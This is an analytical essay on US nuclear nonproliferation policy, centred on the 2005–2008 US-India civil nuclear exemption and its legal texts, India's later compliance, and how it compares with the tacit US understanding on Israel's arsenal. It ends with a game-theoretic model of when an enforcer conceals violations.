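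Critics accept most of Rabinowitz and Miller's facts but dispute their view that US policy was consistent. Leopoldo Nuti, who thinks Cold War needs came first, prefers Rabinowitz's earlier book, *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests*. In the book, Carter valued the NPT and was reluctant to compromise, while Nixon and Reagan cared less about it and were readier to make deals. Reagan concluded the understandings with both South Africa and Pakistan, though the Pakistani one came under heavy strain later in the 1980s. Nuti thinks the article reduces these differences between presidents to a single steady policy. Rajiv (2015), in a review also titled *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests*, likewise concludes from the book that Washington put strategic and commercial interests first and turned a "blind eye" as long as its friends did not test.

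In Israel's case, the critics have the stronger argument about Nixon, but not about his officials. Warnke, Laird, Packard and Richardson tried to stop the program, or at least to halt it before Israel had a finished weapon. Nixon took away their leverage and then asked Meir for the restraint that Rabin had described to Warnke ten months earlier as Israel's existing policy. He may have made that policy more durable by making American goodwill depend on it. But it is hard to call the policy a concession that Washington extracted, because Israel had offered it before Nixon took office.

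## Writing a legal exemption for India, 2005 to 2008

Israel needed no American permit to keep its weapons hidden, so a private understanding between two leaders was enough. India had openly tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and declared itself a nuclear-weapon state. It also wanted power reactors and uranium, which foreign companies could sell only with their governments' permission.

India's own uranium was running short. *India's Nuclear Separation Plan* (Squassoni 2006) reports that India's main mill produced 220 tons of uranium concentrate a year, while the thirteen reactors that ran on natural uranium needed 300. Those reactors ran at 76 percent of capacity in 2004–05, down from 90 percent two years earlier.

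Two rules kept India from importing more. Since 1978 American law had required full-scope safeguards for significant nuclear exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state, a category that included India under the NPT's cutoff date. The NSG adopted the same condition in 1992. These rules affected the fuel supply for two American-built reactors at Tarapur, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2012). The United States had guaranteed their fuel in 1963 but stopped supplying it after 1980. France, China and Russia then supplied it in turn, until Russia stopped in December 2004 at the NSG's insistence.

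### The promises of 2005 and the list of 2006

The White House's *Joint Statement Between President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh*, issued on 18 July 2005, set out the bargain. Bush promised to ask Congress to change American law and other suppliers to change their rules. Singh promised to separate civil nuclear facilities from military ones and open the civil ones to inspection. India would also sign an Additional Protocol, continue its moratorium on testing, follow the NSG's export rules, refrain from spreading enrichment and reprocessing technology, and work toward a treaty to end the production of bomb material. The statement avoided recognizing India as a nuclear-weapon state by calling it a "responsible state with advanced nuclear technology."

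The statement changed no law, and the people who could block the deal had not yet agreed to it. Representative Jim Leach said everyone in Congress wanted warmer relations with India but few were pressing for this commitment. He suggested supporting a permanent seat for India on the UN Security Council instead. Under Secretary of State Nicholas Burns told senators that India had made nuclear trade the central issue.

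India's atomic energy establishment won the first dispute, which was over inspections of fast breeder reactors. These reactors can produce more fissile material than they consume. In February 2006, Anil Kakodkar, who chaired the country's Atomic Energy Commission, insisted that inspectors stay out of them, citing both energy security and India's "minimum credible deterrent." Singh backed him in Parliament. India had also hoped for voluntary safeguards like those of the five nuclear-weapon states, which can withdraw a facility from safeguards. Washington insisted on permanent ones, arguing that anything less would not meet its duty under Article I of the NPT not to assist another country's weapons program.

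Negotiators were still working when Bush reached New Delhi, VOA reported. On 2 March 2006, the two leaders announced a separation plan under which India would place 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards by 2014. Six of the 14 were already under safeguards or would have been anyway because foreign suppliers required it, so the plan added eight. India kept the remaining eight power reactors outside safeguards, along with its breeders, its enrichment plant and Dhruva, a research reactor that most observers assumed made plutonium for weapons. Canada had asked India to put the CIRUS reactor under inspection, but India chose to shut it down in 2010 instead. India would decide for itself which future reactors were civilian.

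### What Congress wanted in return

The Atomic Energy Act already allowed a president to exempt a country from full-scope safeguards, but both chambers of Congress then had to approve the cooperation agreement. The administration asked for a special law in March 2006, and Congress passed the *Henry J. Hyde United States-India Peaceful Atomic Energy Cooperation Act of 2006* that December. The House approved the final text 330 to 59, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-India Nuclear Cooperation*, and the Senate agreed without a recorded vote.

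The Hyde Act let the president waive the full-scope requirement and disregard India's past tests once seven conditions were met. Congress had changed some of the conditions in the administration's draft, which Squassoni lists. The draft required safeguards "in accordance with IAEA practices," and Congress added that they must last "in perpetuity." The draft also required American supply to be consistent with membership of the NSG. Congress instead required the group to approve trade with India by consensus, which gave every member a veto over American exports. Congress loosened one condition, requiring only that India's safeguards agreement be ready to sign rather than in force.

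Congress also reserved a second vote on the agreement itself, banned most exports of enrichment and reprocessing equipment, and required annual reports on India's conduct. The Senate had wanted the president to certify that India was helping to contain Iran's nuclear program, but the final law only required him to report on the matter. Congress had already had some influence on India's policy toward Iran. In February 2006 India voted to report Iran to the Security Council, shortly after the American ambassador warned that Congress would otherwise reject the deal.

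In his *Statement on Signing the Henry J. Hyde United States-India Peaceful Atomic Energy Cooperation Act* (2006), Bush declined to adopt the law's declarations of policy. He also questioned whether Congress could constitutionally tie American exports to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, although his officials repeatedly promised to follow them.

### The "123" agreement

Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires a formal agreement before significant nuclear trade can begin. Negotiators held five rounds of talks between June 2006 and July 2007, according to Outlook India's *Joint Statement of July 18, 2005*. The agreement's text, published in the State Department's *U.S and India Release Text of 123 Agreement* (2007), shows how much India gained.

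India obtained advance consent to reprocess fuel supplied by the United States, provided it built a new plant under safeguards and the two governments agreed on procedures. The United States had given such consent to only three countries and the European atomic energy community, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Issues in US-India Nuclear Cooperation*. India also obtained four assurances about fuel, including US support for a reserve to guard against disruption "over the lifetime of India's reactors" and a US commitment to gather friendly suppliers to restore the flow if a disruption occurred. If foreign fuel stopped, India could take "corrective measures," which the agreement did not define.

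The United States kept the right to end the agreement on a year's notice and to demand its equipment and material back. It would have to consult India first and pay fair market value for whatever it took back.

### Left-wing parties and the IAEA

Singh did not need Parliament's approval for an international agreement, but his government depended on the votes of the Left Front, a bloc of Communist and other left-wing parties that opposed the deal and delayed it for most of a year. In November 2007 they let him open talks with the IAEA on the understanding that he would bring the result back to a joint committee. In July 2008 the government had the text sent to the agency's board without going back to the committee, the left-wing parties withdrew their support, and the government narrowly survived a confidence vote.

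The board approved the safeguards agreement by consensus on 1 August, although Pakistan and several other members had expressed strong reservations. India could add facilities to the agreement without negotiating a new text each time. The *India-IAEA Safeguards Agreement Fact Sheet* (2008) found that the agreement largely followed the agency's standard model, apart from the preamble and one general clause. But the preamble repeated India's claim to "corrective measures," which Kakodkar described as "unspecified sovereign actions." Critics feared that India might use them to withdraw reactors from inspection. Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's director general, replied that the agreement's specific rules on termination overrode any general language.

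### Consensus in Vienna

The United States had shown the NSG a draft exemption in March 2006 that allowed a government to sell to India only if that government was satisfied that India was still keeping its nonproliferation commitments. In August 2008, after consulting New Delhi, the United States submitted a new draft that replaced this condition with a request that governments stay in contact. The Congressional Research Service describes the new draft as weaker in this respect.

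Several members wanted an explicit ban on selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, and an end to all supply if India tested a nuclear weapon. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom accused the United States of using "strong-arm pressure" on six governments that openly opposed the exemption. On 6 September all 45 members agreed to a text that included neither condition.

*Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers' Group (NSG)* (2008) lists India's commitments, including its moratorium on nuclear tests, and bases the new policy on them. It keeps the group's existing call for restraint in sensitive exports and requires members to tell each other about approved sales. Ireland recorded its understanding that no member then intended to sell India enrichment or reprocessing technology. New Zealand declared that an Indian nuclear test would void the exemption,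 but its view did not bind anyone else.

Several governments said that a 5 September statement by India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, had helped persuade them. The Congressional Research Service found no new commitment in it. A day earlier, a spokesman for Mukherjee's own party had said that India was ready to test "not once, not twice but a hundred times" if its interests required it. Mukherjee's statement probably gave reluctant governments a respectable reason to agree more than real assurance.

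### The final vote

Bush sent the agreement to Congress on 10 September. The law required at least 30 days of consultation while Congress was in session, followed by hearings. Squassoni (2008) noted in *Frequently Asked Questions about India, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Next Steps* that too few days remained in the session for this. Congress waived the procedure. The House approved the deal by 298 to 117 on 27 September, and the Senate by 86 to 13 on 1 October.

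Howard Berman, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, could have made it difficult for the deal to pass Congress. In August he had warned Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice that an NSG exemption without the Hyde Act's conditions would put American firms at a disadvantage and endanger support for the deal. He voted for the deal partly because Rice promised that her highest priority at the NSG would be to stop sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries outside the NPT. The NSG adopted that restriction in 2011.

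The approval law, which appears in *Official text of U.S. legislation ratifying civil nuclear deal with India* (2008), made the agreement subject to the Hyde Act. It also declared that the agreement's provisions had the meanings the administration had given Congress. The agreement entered into force on 6 December 2008.

### If India tests again

The negotiators never settled on one answer to this question. Each text provides its own.

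| Text | Consequence of an Indian test | Room for exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act, section 129 | American nuclear exports end once the president finds that a test took place | The president can waive the cutoff after 60 days of congressional session, unless Congress blocks the waiver |
| Hyde Act, section 106 | The special waivers for India lapse | None in the section itself |
| "123" agreement | Testing is not mentioned; either side may end the agreement for any reason | The two sides must consider whether a changed security environment explains the action |
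| India–IAEA agreement | No penalty for a test | India claims a right to "corrective measures" if its foreign fuel is disrupted |
| NSG waiver | Any member can call for consultations | Ending the exemption for all suppliers would take a consensus |

The American cutoff is strict, but the president can waive it. Under section 129, codified in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, Congress can stop a waiver only by enacting a joint resolution, which the president can veto. The law that approved the India deal introduced this wording. The older version let Congress block a waiver without the president's signature, but a 1983 Supreme Court decision had cast doubt on such legislative vetoes.

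Each government described the result in terms its own public would accept. On 13 August 2007 Singh told Parliament that the bilateral agreement did not affect India's right to test. Three days later an Indian newspaper quoted a State Department spokesman as saying that a test would end all nuclear cooperation under the agreement's provisions. Singh's account was closer to the text, which contains no such provision, but the spokesman was nearly right about the outcome, because American law would require Washington to stop nuclear exports after a test unless the president obtained a waiver.

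The fuel reserve made the disagreement more important. Indian officials said they could stockpile enough fuel for the lifetime of their reactors, and a spokesperson for the governing party suggested that the reserve would keep them running after a nuclear test. The Hyde Act called for a reserve no larger than "reasonable reactor operating requirements." Bush told Congress that the fuel assurances were political and not legally binding, and the State Department said the assurances would not protect India from the consequences of a test.

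Unlike the United States, other suppliers had no obligation to stop selling to India after a nuclear test. Squassoni pointed out that a test could therefore end American sales while foreign competitors kept theirs. Congress had told the executive branch to try to prevent this, but neither could compel Russia or France. In December 2009 Russia initialed an agreement promising to continue supplying fuel even if the agreement ended. The United States had done the most to obtain the exemption but faced the strictest penalty, and India could limit the effect of a test on its supplies by buying elsewhere.

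### The argument at the time

The administration argued that decades of isolation had not made India give up its weapons, that India had been fairly careful about exporting nuclear technology, and that it was therefore better to have India help enforce the rules than to keep enforcing them against it. Robert Joseph, the State Department's senior arms control official, called the deal "a substantial net gain for nonproliferation." Burns said it gave outsiders a view of India's program that they had not had for three decades. The administration also wanted a lasting strategic partnership with India, and India had made nuclear trade the test of American sincerity.

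Critics mostly accepted the case for better relations but thought Washington had conceded too much. Scheinman, Miller's co-author, wrote in 2005 with Fred McGoldrick and Harold Bengelsdorf that India was offering "largely symbolic concessions." Robert Einhorn, a former American nonproliferation official, told Congress that several of India's pledges repeated existing policy. India's embassy said much the same of every pledge except those on safeguards. The embassy's statement supports the critics, although a promise to another government can be harder to abandon than a policy a country adopted by itself.

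The Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, called the NSG's decision "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions" in its *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008). It objected that India would receive nuclear trade without the comprehensive safeguards that the rules had required. NPT members had endorsed that requirement in 1995 and 2000. Other critics feared that NPT members would be less willing to accept tighter inspections, and that China would use the exemption to justify sales to Pakistan.

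The most concrete objection was that imported fuel could free Indian uranium for bombs. The thirteen reactors needed about 23 tons each on average, so moving four of them to imports would have covered the annual shortfall of 80 tons, and moving more would have left a surplus. In December 2005 K. Subrahmanyam, an influential Indian strategist, recommended that India classify as many reactors as possible as civilian, run them on imported fuel and save its own uranium for weapons-grade plutonium. Another Indian expert, K. Santhanam, thought that CIRUS and Dhruva could already meet the military's needs, in which case the extra uranium would matter less.

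The concern would have gone away if India had stopped producing bomb material. Joseph said that Washington still wanted a halt but would "not insist on it" for this deal, and Singh told Parliament in August 2006 that India would not accept one. Congress did not make a halt a condition either, but in the Hyde Act it required the president to estimate each year how much uranium India mined, how much of it probably went into weapons, and whether imports had affected how fast India built them.

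## Checking what India gave in return

India has kept most of the promises it made in July 2005, but none of them limited the size of its arsenal.

| Promise | Record to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Separate civil facilities from military ones and open the civil ones to inspection | Largely kept, on a list that India drew up |
| Sign an Additional Protocol | Kept, but with far fewer duties than the standard text |
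| Continue the moratorium on nuclear tests | Kept; the last tests were in 1998 |
| Follow the suppliers' export rules and not spread enrichment or reprocessing technology | No known breach |
| Work toward a treaty ending production of bomb material | No treaty exists, and India is still producing |

### Inspected reactors and their neighbors

India's safeguards agreement took effect in May 2009. In February 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service, President Obama certified to Congress that the facilities India had declared to the IAEA were consistent with its separation plan. In *Fissile Materials in South Asia and the Implications of the U.S.-India Nuclear Deal*, Mian, Nayyar and colleagues (2006) give the schedule for placing the plan's eight additional reactors under safeguards: two new ones in Rajasthan on completion, two older ones there in 2010, two at Kakrapar in 2012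 and two at Narora in 2014.

India appears to have followed the plan, although the public figures do not fully match. Hiroshima for Peace counted ten power reactors under safeguards at the end of 2020, four fewer than the plan's 14. But NIAS reports in *Uranium in India* that inspected reactors use about half the fuel that India's heavy-water reactors need, which is roughly the share they would use if India had opened every reactor it listed to inspection. The lower count may therefore reflect a different way of counting.

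The plan did not cleanly divide civil work from military work. In the text published by Outlook India, the government explained that its weapons program had grown out of research on nuclear power and was "embedded in a larger undifferentiated programme." India kept eight power reactors closed to inspectors, who therefore cannot check what happens to the fuel. These reactors supply the electricity grid and have a combined capacity of 2,350 megawatts, against 1,760 for the eight that India opened.

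In 2016 Robertson and John Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, published *The Three Overlapping Streams of India's Nuclear Power Programs*, which divides India's facilities into civil and inspected, civil and uninspected, and military. They found that options in the safeguards agreement let India use inspected items to help produce uninspected material. An older arrangement at the Tarapur reprocessing plant shows how one facility can serve both inspected and uninspected programs. Mian and colleagues note that inspectors watched the plant while it handled spent fuel from two safeguarded reactors, but that it otherwise stayed outside safeguards.

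In a separate paper, Carlson calls the result an "unverified grey zone." The complaint is that inspectors could not tell whether safeguarded material was benefiting the military program, which is not evidence that it was. Robertson and Carlson proposed that India give up the options in question and put the most sensitive parts of its power industry, such as reprocessing, under continuous inspection.

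The two governments also disagreed about how long inspections must last. The Hyde Act required safeguards "in perpetuity," but in 2008 the Carnegie Endowment observed that India seemed not to accept permanent safeguards on reactors it had built itself and tied their inspection to the supply of foreign fuel. ElBaradei told the IAEA's board that safeguards had "indefinite duration," a phrase both governments could accept.

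### The protocol, the tests and the treaty

India signed its Additional Protocol in 2009 and brought it into force in 2014. The standard protocol requires a state to report on its uranium mines and fuel research, and lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and take environmental samples. India's version deals mainly with reporting nuclear exports and gives inspectors none of that extra access. It can help the IAEA trace goods that reach other countries, but it reveals little about India. A full protocol would have suited India poorly anyway, because its main purpose is to find secret nuclear work, and India openly runs a weapons program closed to inspectors.

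The test moratorium may be India's biggest concession. The Week's *How big is India's nuclear arsenal* (2026), which reports an estimate by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), notes that the 1998 tests proved a fission bomb but left India's progress on more powerful thermonuclear designs highly uncertain. Further tests could resolve that uncertainty. The Indian army think tank CLAWS published an article (2010) complaining that the deal had taken away India's right ever to test again. That overstates the legal restriction, since no text forbids a test, but testing would put India's fuel and reactor imports at risk.

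India joined three export control groups between 2016 and 2018, covering missile technology, conventional arms and dual-use goods, and chemical and biological materials. The Obama administration had promised in 2010 to support India's membership of a fourth group, the NSG. China opposed India's application in 2016, and Carlson thought consensus unlikely unless India amended its separation plan and safeguards agreement.

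Pakistan, which has a smaller plutonium stock than India, blocked negotiations on the bomb-material treaty for years, so India has had no text to accept or refuse. India's promise therefore required nothing of it in practice. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), India was still producing plutonium for weapons and enriched uranium for submarines.

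Robert Einhorn had warned Congress, in testimony published by the Washington think tank CSIS, that the deal left India "complete freedom" to expand its production of bomb material. The deal also did not cap warheads or restrict how India deployed them. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that India has since fielded a missile able to carry several warheads and may have begun to deploy a few weapons on a submarine.

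### How imported fuel could free uranium for bombs

Mian and colleagues, four physicists working in the United States, Pakistan and India, quantified the uranium objection. They started from the uranium India mined at home, because the deal barred India from using imported fuel in uninspected reactors. Their estimates of both production and demand are higher than those Squassoni gave Congress, partly because they counted military uses and assumed that the reactors ran at 80 percent of capacity.

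| Tons of domestic uranium a year | 2006, without imports | After 2014, with imports |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | 430 | 338 |
| Reactors making weapons plutonium | 35 | 29 |
| Enrichment | 10 | 10 |
| Total need | 475 | About 380 |
| Domestic production | Under 300 | 450–500, if new mines opened |
| Balance | Short by at least 175 | Surplus of 70–120 |

The reactors due for inspection, and two in Rajasthan that were already under safeguards but ran on Indian uranium, would need about 300 tons a year. If India had to supply that itself after 2014, it would need about 680 tons a year in total and would still be short even with the new mines. If it bought the 300 tons abroad, it would have a surplus.

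India could turn the surplus into weapons plutonium by removing fuel early from one of its closed power reactors. Uranium that stays in a reactor longer yields more energy, but it also builds up plutonium-240, an isotope that can set off a bomb too early. In normal operation, plutonium-240 makes up more than 22 percent of the plutonium in spent fuel from India's heavy-water reactors. Removing the fuel after a seventh of the usual exposure lowers that share to about 5 percent, the level weapon designers want, but the reactor then uses about seven times as much uranium.

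Each ton treated this way yields about 0.9 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium, so 70 to 120 tons would give 60 to 100 kilograms a year, enough for 12 to 20 bombs at five kilograms each. India's existing production was enough for about seven a year. Reusing uranium recovered from spent fuel could stretch the supply further, if India's reprocessing plants had the capacity.

The larger danger was the prototype fast breeder reactor, which Mian and colleagues expected to make about 130 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year. In the summary of a July 2006 draft, they calculated that India could reach 40 to 50 bombs' worth a year from all sources, "should it choose to do so." But they acknowledged that the breeder would have stayed outside inspection even without the deal. Only the extra plutonium from power reactors resulted directly from imported fuel. The separation plan opened eight reactors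 to inspection, which cut the yearly output of uninspected reactor-grade plutonium, which can be used in a cruder bomb, from about 2,200 kilograms to 1,250.

Ashley Tellis of the Carnegie Endowment rejected the argument in *Atoms for War* (2006). He put India's reserves at 78,000 tons of uranium and calculated that all its reactors would need no more than about 36,000 tons over their remaining lives, including enough to make plutonium for more than 2,000 weapons. India was separating 24 to 40 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, far less than it could, so Tellis concluded that it did not want the largest possible arsenal. He attributed the uranium shortage to too little mining and milling and expected it to pass.

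The two sides were measuring different things. Mian and colleagues also thought India had plenty of ore, and they estimated larger reserves than Tellis did. They were concerned about how much uranium the mills produced each year, and local opposition over health risks was delaying new mines. NIAS's later estimate of India's uranium resources, about three times an earlier figure of 60,000 tons, supports Tellis's view that ore was plentiful. But the shortage has lasted longer than he expected. In August 2026, a parliamentary panel said India still depended on imports and that domestic output covered about 30 percent of what a planned, much larger reactor fleet would need (News Arena India, 2026).

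### The surge that did not come

Mian and colleagues estimated that India held about 500 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium in 2006. The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimated about 730 kilograms, give or take 170, for the beginning of 2026, according to The Week. The two estimates use different methods, so the increase could be anywhere from 60 to 400 kilograms. Even 400 kilograms is too small for the feared surge. If India had used its whole surplus from 2014 on, it would have added 720 to 1,200 kilograms in twelve years, not counting production from Dhruva, its dedicated plutonium reactor.

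India's warhead count has grown steadily. Kristensen and Norris (2012), in *New Nuclear Notebook*, estimated 80 to 100, and SIPRI estimated about 190 in January 2026. That is an increase of roughly seven a year, the rate India's plutonium production could already support before the deal.

These estimates are weaker evidence than they look. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries* attributes India's weapons-grade plutonium to CIRUS and Dhruva alone, so its total would miss plutonium from a power reactor that India had secretly switched to military use. Warhead estimates depend partly on the same plutonium figures, but also on the number of missiles, aircraft and submarines that could carry the weapons, and FAS thinks India is unlikely to build many more warheads than it can launch. India could therefore have a hidden stock of plutonium, but it is much less likely to have a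 hidden arsenal several times the estimated size.

The breeder could not have contributed much, because it was years late. Its builders first aimed for 2010 and later for April 2016, and India began loading fuel only in March 2024. *While the World Watched Iran, India Quietly Made a Nuclear Breakthrough* (Pereira 2026) celebrated its progress in April 2026. The most serious part of the 2006 forecast is therefore still untested. India also holds roughly ten tons of uninspected reactor-grade plutonium, with a very wide margin of error. The panel does not count it as directly available for weapons because India intends it as breeder fuel, but India could use part of a working breeder's fuel cycle to make material better suited to weapons. Poor performance at India's reprocessing plants, which the Carnegie Endowment noted in 2016, has been another limit.

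India's supply of submarine fuel has grown faster. Mian and colleagues estimated that India had produced 460 to 700 kilograms of highly enriched uranium by 2006. The panel's estimate for the start of 2024 is 5.7 tons, give or take two, enriched to about 30 percent. That enrichment level is well below the usual weapons grade, and making the fuel took far less natural uranium than the power reactors use, but the fuel went into a military program closed to inspectors.

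So far Tellis's judgment of India's intentions has proved more accurate than the fear of a rapid buildup, but that does not refute the point about uranium. Without imports, India would have had to choose between its power stations and its weapons program whenever its mines produced too little uranium. The exemption removed the need to choose, and the arsenal kept growing.

### What Washington gained

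In September 2008 India's foreign secretary wrote in a letter that India intended to buy at least 10,000 megawatts of reactors from American companies if the commercial terms were acceptable. No American company has built a reactor in India under the agreement. The Congressional Research Service reported that by mid-2012 Westinghouse had only agreed to negotiate a contract for preliminary work.

The main obstacle was a law that India's parliament adopted in August 2010. International conventions generally make a plant's operator liable for a nuclear accident, but the Indian law made suppliers liable as well. Liability was a sensitive issue in India, where a gas leak from an American-owned pesticide plant in Bhopal had killed thousands of people in 1984. India signed a convention on nuclear compensation that October and argued that its law was compatible with it, but many observers disagreed.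 According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in India*, the conflict has limited foreign reactor technology in the country ever since.

Other countries got business sooner, although the United States had put far more political effort into the exemption than France or Russia had. The French company AREVA had delivered 300 tons of uranium by March 2012, about a year's supply for the reactors in Mian and colleagues' calculation. Russia was already building two reactors at Kudankulam under an older contract. The liability law that hurt American firms also worried French companies.

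In December 2025 India replaced its 2010 nuclear liability law and its 1962 atomic energy law with the Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India (SHANTI) Act, which opened the industry to limited private participation. India wants 100 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2047. World Nuclear News' *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules* (2026) describes draft rules that the government released in August 2026, with comments due by 4 September. A foreign reactor design would need approval from its home country's regulator and would have to be running somewhere already. Companies could get approval in principle before choosing a site or a technology, so that they could negotiate with reactor vendors.

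The draft rules require operators to carry insurance or other financial security until they have removed all spent fuel from the storage pool, according to *SHANTI Act draft rules set operator liability, financial safeguards for private nuclear push* (Jacob, 2026). Experts would review the limits on operators' liability every five years. The new law repeals the statute that American companies had objected to, but it came 17 years after the exemption, and those companies will have to compete for any orders.

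The political returns also came slowly. After the liability law passed, Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center wrote that the 27,000 American jobs advertised by the deal's backers were now very unlikely to appear. American defense companies had hoped the deal would give them priority for a large Indian fighter contract, but they lost it. India had not voted as Washington wished at the IAEA or the Security Council. Krepon did find that defense cooperation was improving, though less than supporters had predicted.

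Cooperation has gone further since then. India signed military logistics and communications agreements with the United States and works with it, Japan and Australia in the Quad. India also kept buying Russian weapons and, after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, bought large amounts of Russian oil. The Trump administration imposed extra tariffs on India in 2025 over the oil purchases. American supporters of the deal had hoped that India would help balance China. SIPRI finds that India's nuclear planning now puts more emphasis on longer-range weapons apparently meant for China. Those weapons help balance China, but India had its own reasons to build them and the agreement did not require them.

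## Choosing between a secret understanding and a legal exemption

The United States accepted Israel's weapons through a tacit, unpublished understanding and India's through a formal exemption. The two arrangements differ in how long they last, whether they can include inspections, how well they survive public disclosure, how much they encourage other countries to seek the same treatment, and how the enforcing power can end them.

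### What each form can do

A tacit understanding binds only the leaders who made it. After the 1991 Gulf War, Israel pushed to put the 1969 bargain in writing, according to The Forward's *Revealed*. Bill Clinton signed the first of the secret presidential letters as part of a deal for Israel to join the 1998 Wye River talks with the Palestinians. He promised that no future American arms-control initiative would detract from Israel's "deterrent capabilities," according to JNS's *Trump pledges not to pressure Israel on nuclear issue*, but the letter did not commit the next president. Haaretz's *Time for Israel to Drop Nuclear Ambiguity* says that the Israeli prime minister customarily asks each new president for a new letter after their first meeting. Israeli officials worried that Barack Obama would delay signing. When Donald Trump's aides moved into the White House, they found no copies of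 the earlier letters, which had gone to the archives. Israel had kept its own copies, so it knew more about the American promise than the new administration did.

The 2008 agreement with India stayed in force when Obama took office, so India did not need a new letter from him. His administration carried out the agreement. A later president can end it on a year's notice, but only through a public decision, whereas a tacit understanding can lapse because nobody renews it.

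Only a formal exemption can easily include inspections. An honest inspector at Dimona after 1969 would have confirmed the arsenal that Washington had agreed to ignore, and a misleading report would have made Washington vouch for the site. India's exemption, by contrast, opened at least some additional reactors to inspectors.

A legal exemption is public from the start, so exposure doesn't threaten it. A tacit understanding can also survive considerable exposure, as long as neither government confirms anything. Researchers at the Federation of American Scientists put Israel's arsenal at 90 warheads in November 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's nuclear arsenal in focus amid questions over Dimona construction*, and official policy did not change.

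U.S. silence about Israel's nuclear weapons has become harder to defend in Congress. In May 2026, after the United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran, thirty House Democrats led by Joaquin Castro asked the State Department for information about the weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Democratic Lawmakers Challenge U.S. Policy on Israeli Nuclear Weapons* (2026) calls this a rare challenge to the policy. The department referred the lawmakers to the Israeli government. In June, Castro asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio directly whether Israel has nuclear weapons, and Rubio answered that "most of the world assesses that they do," according to the Office of Congressman Castro's *Castro Demands Answers from Secretary Rubio on Israel's Nuclear Capabilities*. Rubio also reaffirmed the policy of not acknowledging the weapons.

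Some administration officials shared the lawmakers' concern. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Some House Democrats press Trump to break silence on Israel’s nuclear arsenal* (2026) reports that they had often discussed whether Israel might use a nuclear weapon if missile fire overwhelmed its air defenses and killed unusually large numbers of civilians. Congress has an interest in that question when American forces are fighting alongside Israel's, but the understanding makes it hard to discuss in public.

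Ending the understanding would also be awkward. A president could do it in one sentence, but acknowledging Israel's weapons might trigger sanctions or arms embargoes meant for countries that seek the bomb, according to *60 years of denial about Israel’s nuclear weapons program* (2026), a CNN report published in Egypt Independent. Threatening to end the understanding is therefore too severe a response to most breaches. If Israel did carry out the suspected nuclear test of 1979, Washington could hardly have punished it without revealing that it had itself kept silent for a decade. The Indian agreement has written procedures for ending it, although Washington cannot by itself withdraw the permission it won for other suppliers to sell to India.

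Silence seems to limit imitation better than a legal exemption, since it gives other governments no text to cite. Matthew Kroenig told CNN that an Israeli announcement might increase the pressure on other countries in the region to follow. But The Washington Post's *Israel has nukes. It’s time to admit it* (2024), an opinion article, argues that official silence gives policymakers cover to avoid other proliferation problems, such as North Korea's. The benefit of silence depends on what other countries already know and how they would react to confirmation.

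### When an enforcer should hide a violation

The political scientists Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) that exposing violations can cause reactive proliferation, in which a state seeks a weapon because it learns that another state has one. The state may feel directly threatened by a neighbor's bomb, or it may conclude that violations are common and that it would suffer less for breaking the rule than it had thought. Their argument qualifies the common assumption that exposure strengthens a rule by bringing punishment and reassuring those who comply.

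Their model has three players: a suspect that might build a bomb, an enforcer with good intelligence, and an observer that cannot see what the suspect does. The game runs as follows:

1. The suspect, which may have much or little to gain from a bomb, decides whether to build one.
2. If it does, the enforcer sees the violation, learns whether its own leverage is strong or weak, and either hides the violation or publicizes it.
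3. After publicity, the suspect either gives up its program and escapes punishment or continues and accepts the punishment.
4. The observer decides whether to build a bomb of its own.

The enforcer wants as many states as possible to keep the rules, and hiding a violation has a small disadvantage for it. If the suspect would yield, publicity is the better choice because both the suspect and the observer end up without weapons. If the suspect would not yield, hiding the violation is worthwhile only when the observer would arm on learning of it but would otherwise keep the rules. If the observer would make the same choice whatever it learned, hiding achieves nothing.

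### What the observer makes of silence

The observer knows that the enforcer sometimes hides things, so it has to judge what silence means. Its decision depends on five quantities:

- Ω is the value the observer places on each state that keeps the rules, including itself.
- *b* is the observer's net benefit from having a bomb, before counting any need to match the suspect.
- *d* is the security it gains by matching a suspect that has armed.
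- *p* is the chance that the suspect has little to gain from a bomb and has therefore kept the rules.
- *q* is the chance that the enforcer has strong leverage, enough to make even a determined suspect give in.

Suppose Ω = 5, *b* = 3 and *d* = 4. If the suspect has complied, the observer gets 10 by complying too (5 for each compliant state) and 8 by arming (5 for the suspect's compliance plus 3), so complying is better by Ω − *b* = 2. If the suspect has secretly armed, the observer gets 5 by complying and 7 by arming, so complying is worse by *d* + *b* − Ω = 2.

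The observer can hear nothing for two reasons. The suspect may have kept the rules, which has probability *p*. Or the suspect may be determined and the enforcer's leverage weak, which has probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). A determined suspect facing a strong enforcer does not produce silence, because the enforcer would have exposed the program and stopped it. The observer therefore stays compliant if

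*p*(Ω − *b*) > (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)(*d* + *b* − Ω).

With these values, if the enforcer is as likely as not to have strong leverage (*q* = 0.5), the observer keeps the rules when *p* is above one third. If the chance of strong leverage is only 0.2, *p* has to be above about 0.44. An observer with *p* = 0.4 would therefore comply in the first case, where silence leaves it 57 percent confident that the suspect has no bomb, and arm in the second, where its confidence is only 45 percent.

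An enforcer hides a program because its leverage has failed, but its silence reassures others only if they believe its leverage usually works. Doubts about American power therefore make American silence less reassuring, even if nothing about the suspect has changed. If no available punishment would stop a determined suspect, the enforcer would hide the program whether its leverage was strong or weak, so *q* drops out of the condition. In the example, *p* would then have to exceed one half.

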